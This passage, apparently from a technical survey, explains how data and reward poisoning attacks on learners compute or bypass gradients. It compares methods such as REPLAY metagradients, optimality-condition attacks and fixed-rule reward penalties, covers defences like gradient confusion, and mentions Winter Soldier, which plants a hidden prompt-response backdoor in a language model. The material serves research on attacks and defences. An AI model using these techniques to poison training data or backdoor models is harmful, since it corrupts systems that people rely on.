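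Banihashem and colleagues mention other research on learners that tolerate arbitrary changes to a limited number of episodes. That limit is closer to the attack budget in VA2C-P, which caps the number of poisoned batches.

### Adding noise to the answers

Since the direct gradient relies on small differences, a defender might try to hide them in noise. Researchers have studied this defence mostly against attacks on classifiers that have finished training. The attacker tries to change one image so that the fixed classifier gets it wrong. It sends slightly altered versions of the image to the classifier and uses the returned probabilities to estimate a gradient with respect to the pixels, for instance by evolution strategies with a baseline.

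*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, limiting attacks to 1,000 queries per image. Without a defence, one attack based on estimated gradients succeeded on 82.68% of images. Adding random noise to the input image cut this to 11.63%, and adding it to the classifier's output scores cut it to 12.53%. These defences also reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by 1 and 0.6 percentage points respectively.

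An attacker can average out such noise by making more queries. If the noise makes the standard deviation of each answer ten times larger, the attacker needs 100 times as many queries to estimate the slope equally precisely. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, but not for one with no limit.

Javeri and colleagues therefore propose a defence without randomness, called gradient confusion. It changes the returned probabilities so that their gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the top class the same and limiting the total change. Because the same image always gets the same answer, averaging doesn't remove the distortion. The defence reduced the success rate of the attack above to 0.94% with no loss of accuracy, but classification took about 15% longer.

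They also tested two attacks designed to get around defences, using images from ImageNet, a much larger collection:

| Defence | Averaging over ten answers | Reversing direction when progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling of the scores | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Adversarial attack on attackers, which reverses the slope of the score locally | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

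Gradient confusion has the lowest success rate if the attacker uses the better of the two. However, averaging is not a demanding test for it, because ten identical answers contain no more information than one.

The distortion is also fairly mild. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed gradient differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. An attacker who takes small steps 27 degrees away from the true gradient still makes 89% as much progress as one who follows it exactly. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the measured angles alone do not prove why the defence holds up better.

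### Noise in the learner's update

When an attacker has to query a classifier, the defender can distort every answer the attacker sees. In the direct gradient method, the attacker instead reruns the update on its own copy of the learner, where the defender cannot count the reruns or change their results. The defender would therefore have to add noise to the learner's update itself.

Noise is a weaker defence against an attacker who runs a copy of the learner than against one who queries it, because the attacker with a copy can use the same random seeds in both runs of a finite difference. For the smooth two-action learner with noisy rewards, about 40 pairs of updates per reward are enough to estimate the slope to within 10%.

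Noise that makes the outcome jump is harder for the attacker to overcome. Against the greedy learner with Gumbel noise, the attacker would need about 4,800 pairs of updates for the same precision at Δ = 0.1, even with shared seeds. The noise also lowers the learner's average performance under unpoisoned rewards from 1 to 0.73.

A fixed distortion like gradient confusion would work even less well against the direct gradient method. If the learner changed its update to produce misleading gradients, a white-box attacker would copy the changed update and obtain the correct slopes for it. The distortion would mislead only an attacker whose copy still ran the standard algorithm, so it would work only while the learner kept the change secret.

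## Exact gradients and other substitutes

A single backward pass through the learner's update gives every slope that the direct gradient method estimates one at a time. The earlier formula for PPO carried the effect of the rewards forwards from one optimiser step to the next. Unrolled differentiation usually works backwards from the final performance, which takes far less computation when there are many inputs.

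### Working backwards through training

Write s_t for the learner's full state after t steps, meaning its parameters and the optimiser's running averages, and z for the inputs that someone wants to change, such as rewards or pixels. Each step computes s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z). Let a_t be the derivative of final performance with respect to s_t. Ordinary backpropagation gives a_T, for the last state, and the chain rule gives the rest:

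a_t = a_{t+1} · ∂h_t/∂s_t.

Each step also contributes a_{t+1} · ∂h_t/∂z to the derivative with respect to z. Once the pass reaches the start of training, these contributions sum to the exact slope for every input.

For example, the one-weight learner from the previous section starts at w = 0 and takes one step on a poisoned example at x = 10, then two steps on normal examples, so w goes to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The final loss on a normal example is w²/2, so its derivative with respect to the final weight is 1.25. Each normal step halves the weight, so the derivative is 0.625 with respect to the weight before the last step and 0.3125 with respect to the weight before that. Any change in x changes the weight after the poisoned step by half as much, so the derivative with respect to x is about 0.156.

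Here the factor of one half is the same at every step. In a neural network the factor depends on the weights at that step, so the backward pass needs all the states in reverse order. Storing them takes memory proportional to the length of training. A CartPole policy trained with PPO needs little memory for this. The policy and a value network of similar size have about 9,200 parameters in total, and the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter. At 640 steps per update, the states take up about 70 megabytes. For a model with two billion parameters, each state takes up about 24 gigabytes, so 4,096 states would take up nearly 100 terabytes.

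Working forwards avoids this storage, but the program has to carry a separate derivative for each input, so the computation grows with the number of inputs, as it does for the direct gradient.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save memory by recomputing states. If the order of the data and all other randomness stay fixed, a program can delete a state and recover it later by rerunning training from an earlier one. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides training into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and continues until it holds k consecutive states. After differentiating through these, it deletes them and rebuilds the ones before. For T steps, REPLAY stores about k·log_k T states and runs training 1 + log_k T times. For 4,096 steps, the formulas give:

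| Segments per division, k | States stored | Runs of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 13 |
| 8 | 32 | 5 |
| 64 | 128 | 3 |
| 4,096 (every state saved) | 4,096 | 2 |

The backward pass also requires extra computation, because it differentiates a calculation that already contains gradients. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the specialised software that speeds up normal training does not yet support it.

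### Training that responds smoothly

An exact gradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, it often returned infinite values, and following the finite ones generally did not help. They attribute this to final models that respond erratically to small changes in the inputs, and recommend adjusting the training routine until it responds smoothly.

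Their test of smoothness, which they call empirical metasmoothness, uses finite differences. It trains the model three times, with inputs z, z + hv and z + 2hv, where v is a random direction and h a small number. For each parameter j, let Δ_j be the change from the first model to the second and Δ′_j the change from the second to the third. The score is

Ŝ = sum over j of w_j · sign(Δ_j) · sign(Δ′_j),

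where the weights w_j add up to 1 and are proportional to how far each parameter moves between the first model and the third. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction, and −1 that every parameter turned back.

The two-action learners reach both extremes of the score. When r1 rises from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.2, the vanilla policy gradient learner's parameter rises both times, which gives a score of 1. The PPO learner's parameter falls from 0.493 to 0.409, because the learner stops one step earlier, and then rises to 0.446, which gives a score of −1. With h = 0.01, the three runs miss the jump and PPO also scores 1, so h should be about as large as the changes the attacker plans to make.

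Engstrom and colleagues measured the score for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, with the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as inputs. The score rose when they made the network wider, scaled down its outputs or normalised activations before each nonlinearity instead of after it, though accuracy fell slightly. The score also predicted how far gradient steps could raise the loss on held-out images.

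### Poisoning a whole training run

To test the method as an attack, Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. In each round they trained a new network from scratch on the current data and calculated the metagradient of its loss on a sample of validation images. They then raised each pixel and label value of the 1,000 images by a fixed amount if its slope was positive, lowered it by the same amount if negative, and clipped the results to valid values. Yang and colleagues used a similar loop, but with a single training step instead of a whole run. Estimating the gradient for the pixels alone by the direct method would take more than three million training runs per round.

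The attack reduced test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The 14% drop the paper reports is therefore in percentage points, or about 16% of the original accuracy. The main text describes 12 passes through the training data, but a table in the appendix lists 18.

GradCancel, the best earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. It first finds parameters that perform badly, then chooses poisoned data that make the total training gradient zero at those parameters. Lu, Kamath and Yu, who developed GradCancel, reported a larger drop. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values.

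The one-weight model suggests why that requirement matters so much. An attacker with one poisoned example among 99 normal ones can hold w at 5 only if the average gradient there is zero, which requires x = 500. If valid values of x stop at 10, the attacker can raise the weight only to 0.1.

Although smaller, the fall to 78% is much stronger evidence of danger than the 8.84% that Yang and colleagues reached with one image, because this network trained from scratch with 39 normal images for every altered one. However, the attacker knew the other training images and the training procedure, and attacked a learner modified to be smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard version of the network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Someone attacking PPO could similarly calculate gradients on a copy with a smooth curve in place of the hard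 clip, but the poisoned rewards would have to work on the real learner too.

Later work uses gradients through training for other kinds of data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) differentiates through the training of regression models, which predict numbers, to adjust both the features and the target values of the poisoned examples. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients to optimise artificial training text so that a language model trained on it acquires a chosen property.

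### Learning rewards that help the learner

In the two-action case, a reward designer who can move the rewards a distance of at most 0.2 helps the learner by raising r1 by 0.141 and lowering r2 by the same amount. The updated learner then picks the better action with probability 0.783 instead of 0.731. An attacker with the same limit reduces the probability to 0.672.

Zheng, Oh and Singh's 2018 method, described earlier, trains a network to supply such rewards. Their designer needs one set of network parameters, ω, that gives useful bonuses in every batch, while an attacker can choose new numbers each time. The chain rule connects the two problems:

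dη/dω = sum over i of (dη/dr_i) · (∂r_i/∂ω).

A direct gradient could estimate how each reward affects the learner's performance, and backpropagation could compute how the reward network's parameters affect each reward. The chain rule would combine the two. The designer would then need one perturbed update for each reward in the batch, however many parameters the network has.

Exact gradients are harder to compute for a whole reinforcement learning run than for a single update. After each update, the learner collects new data by sampling actions in an environment that is usually not differentiable. Unrolled differentiation can capture how the rewards affect the optimiser steps on one batch, but not how they affect the data in the next batch.

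Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrated behaviour, avoids the problem if the demonstrations stay fixed during training. *GUILD* (2026) gives each demonstration a weight and uses REPLAY to calculate how each weight affects the trained policy's performance, to guide what data to collect next. The calculation covers the full training run, but it is used to value demonstrations rather than to design rewards.

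### Writing down the conditions for an optimum

If a learner solves its problem exactly, implicit differentiation can replace the backward pass wherever the optimum changes smoothly with the rewards. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the approximations usually used for large neural networks lose any guarantee of correctness. Implicit differentiation also handles only quantities that appear in the learner's loss, so it works for rewards but not for a learning rate, which affects only the path to the optimum.

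A targeted attacker can avoid using derivatives of the learner. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) attack a learner that works from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The learner estimates transition probabilities from counts, averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, and computes the best policy for the estimated environment. Most small changes in reward leave its policy the same, but a few make it jump, so the direct gradient is usually zero.

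Ma and colleagues look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes a chosen policy optimal. Write R̂(s, a) for the average poisoned reward, P̂ for the estimated transition probabilities and π† for the target policy. The conditions are

- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)), and
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every other action a,

where m is a positive margin. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a and then following the target policy. The usual equation for an optimal policy contains a maximum over the next action. Here the margin condition ensures that the target action attains this maximum, so the target action can take its place. All the conditions are then linear, and standard software can find the best attack. Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for every target policy.

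One of their test environments has two states. In each state, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other state gives 0. The data contain each action once in each state, and γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with a margin of 1. If moving gives a reward of b in both states, always moving gives a discounted return of 10b. Staying once for a reward of c and then always moving gives c + 9b, so the margin condition requires b − c = 1. The smallest change that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1, at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original rewards.

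This attack needs a learner that reaches the optimum and an environment simple enough to model, so it does not suit PPO with a neural network. It also needs a target policy, because an untargeted attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every policy that might do harm. With ten states and two actions, there are already 1,024 deterministic policies.

### Replacing conditions with penalties

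Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, adapt the approach for an attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities. Their attacker can alter the recorded next states as well as the rewards. In place of the margin conditions, they add a penalty to the cost of the attack:

(ρ/2) · sum of max(0, Q(s, a) + m − Q(s, π†(s)))²,

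where the sum covers every action other than the target. The attacker can then improve the attack with small gradient steps, using transitions that it observes while the learner trains.

The weight ρ has to become large. Suppose the attacker wants the greedy two-action learner to choose action 2 with a margin of 0.1, and the penalty for changing the rewards is half the squared change. The best attack then lowers r1 and raises r2 by the same amount, 1.1ρ/(1 + 2ρ). With ρ = 1 the rewards become (0.63, 0.37), and the learner still picks action 1. Action 2 has the higher reward only when ρ exceeds 5. Li and colleagues therefore increase ρ as the attack proceeds.

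Li and colleagues treat the equation for Q as a small inner problem whose solution is the poisoned reward. They do not turn the equation into a penalty, because a squared error is hard to estimate from single samples. If the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct prediction is the average, 0.5, yet its squared error on any one sample is 0.25. An unbiased estimate needs two independent samples of what follows the same state and action, which an attacker watching a learner rarely gets. Li and colleagues tested the attack in a maze, which has far fewer states than the tasks of Sun and colleagues.

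### Matching gradients instead of outcomes

Gradient alignment, also called gradient matching, avoids running the learner's training inside the attack. The attacker calculates the parameter change that would serve the attack, then adjusts the poisoned data until the training gradient on that data points in the same direction as the change. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes this as a recent and effective technique for poisoning data.

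*Winter Soldier* (2025) aims to make a language model give a secret response to a secret prompt, without including either in the training text. It starts from a trained model and searches for other text whose gradient is close to that of the secret sequence. Since words are discrete, it optimises probabilities over possible words and then samples from them. Matching gradients in this way is appealing for large models because the attacker never has to differentiate through the long training run that the poisoned text is meant to influence.

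For vanilla policy gradient, aligning gradients is easy because the training gradient is linear in the rewards. For PPO, this gradient describes only the first optimiser step, because it changes as the policy moves. How alignment is measured also matters. In the two-action case there is one parameter, so each gradient points either up or down, and the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of alignment, is always 1 or −1. An attacker can tell from the product of the two gradients, but not from the cosine, that a smaller gap between the rewards would help.

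A still simpler substitute is the gradient through a model that has finished training. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) use it to defend against intruders who record a machine's signals to learn how it works. The team trains 30 networks to predict the speed of a simulated motor, finds the changes in the recorded signals that most increase the networks' errors, and averages those changes. New networks trained on the altered signals made larger errors than networks trained on signals with random noise of equal size. But the gradient measures how an altered input affects a finished network, so the method works only if this is related to how training on that input changes a new network.

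### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can treat poisoning as a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the learner, acts by changing the rewards, and is rewarded according to how much this harms the learner's later behaviour. Unlike the greedy attack of Sun and colleagues, this approach takes long-term effects into account, but the attacker may have to practise on many complete training runs. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier attacks on small, tabular learners could need at least as much computation as the learner.

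That paper uses fixed rules instead. Its action-inducing attack picks a random policy and subtracts a constant from the reward whenever the learner departs from that policy. Its action-evasion attack subtracts the constant whenever the learner does what the random policy would do, to try to rule out some essential actions. Both attacks usually did serious damage to the learners tested, which included PPO, soft actor-critic and deep Q-networks, while changing between 0.5% and 20% of rewards. They failed in a few cases, such as with one deep Q-network on LunarLander.

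Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a targeted attack:

poisoned reward = true reward − Δ_p · d(a, π†(s)),

where Δ_p is the largest penalty and d measures how far the learner's action is from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker has to store only the target policy. In the two-action case, subtracting 1.1 from the reward for action 1 makes action 2 better by 0.1. If the learner then takes action 1 in 5% of 1,000 rounds, the changes add up to 55. The attack that turns (1, 0) into (0.45, 0.55) gives action 2 the same margin, but changes the reward in every round, for a total of 550.

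The penalties have to be large when they apply. In one experiment, Xu and Singh allowed changes of up to 3 per step in MountainCar, where the normal reward is −1 per step, and up to 50 in HalfCheetah. Sun and colleagues' method instead spreads smaller changes over a batch, which may be harder to notice in any single reward.

Both papers compare their rules with VA2C-P, the full attack of Sun and colleagues. For PPO on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the rule-based attack in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks* took 135.7 seconds and VA2C-P took 7,049.5, or 52 times as long. The paper also reports that the rule-based attack, adapted to the limits that Sun and colleagues use, did more damage. Xu and Singh found that their targeted attack had a similar speed advantage over VA2C-P and about the same effect, but they call the comparison unfair. VA2C-P requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm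 and has access to the whole batch before changing any reward, while a rule must be applied to each reward as it arrives.

The difference in speed is more an argument against finite differences than against gradients in general. If reruns of the update take up most of VA2C-P's running time, unrolled differentiation could remove much of that time for PPO, whose states easily fit in memory. The rules would still have the advantage of working on a learner whose algorithm the attacker doesn't know.

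In the table, d is the number of inputs the attacker may change.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Cost per gradient | Main error | Learners it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | A copy of the update that it can run | d + 1 updates | Curvature, noise and jumps between the two points | Any learner with a short update and few inputs |
| Random directions | The same | 2 updates per direction, with about d directions for a good estimate | Scatter from the choice of directions | The same, when a rough gradient is enough |
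| Unrolled differentiation | The code of every training step | A few updates, whatever d is, plus memory for saved states | Misses jumps; slopes can become infinite | Learners that take many smooth steps |
| Implicit differentiation | The learner's objective and its optimum | One solved update and a set of linear equations | Learner stops before the optimum | Learners with a single, curved optimum |
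| Optimality conditions | The data, the learner's algorithm and a target policy | No gradient; one convex problem | The model doesn't match the learner | Exact planners in small environments |
| Penalties | Observed transitions, the possible next states and a target policy | One sampled transition per small step | Penalty too weak; sampling noise | Learners that reach an optimum in small environments |
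| Gradient alignment | A model similar to the learner | A few backward passes | Ignores how the gradient changes during training | Large models that are too slow to retrain |
| Learned attack | A simulator and a practice learner | No gradient of the update; many training runs in advance | The real learner differs from the practice one | Small learners that are quick to train |
| Fixed rule | The learner's states and actions as they occur | No gradient; one policy evaluation per step | Target policy is harmless, or the penalty is too small | Most learners that explore and then settle on the best action |
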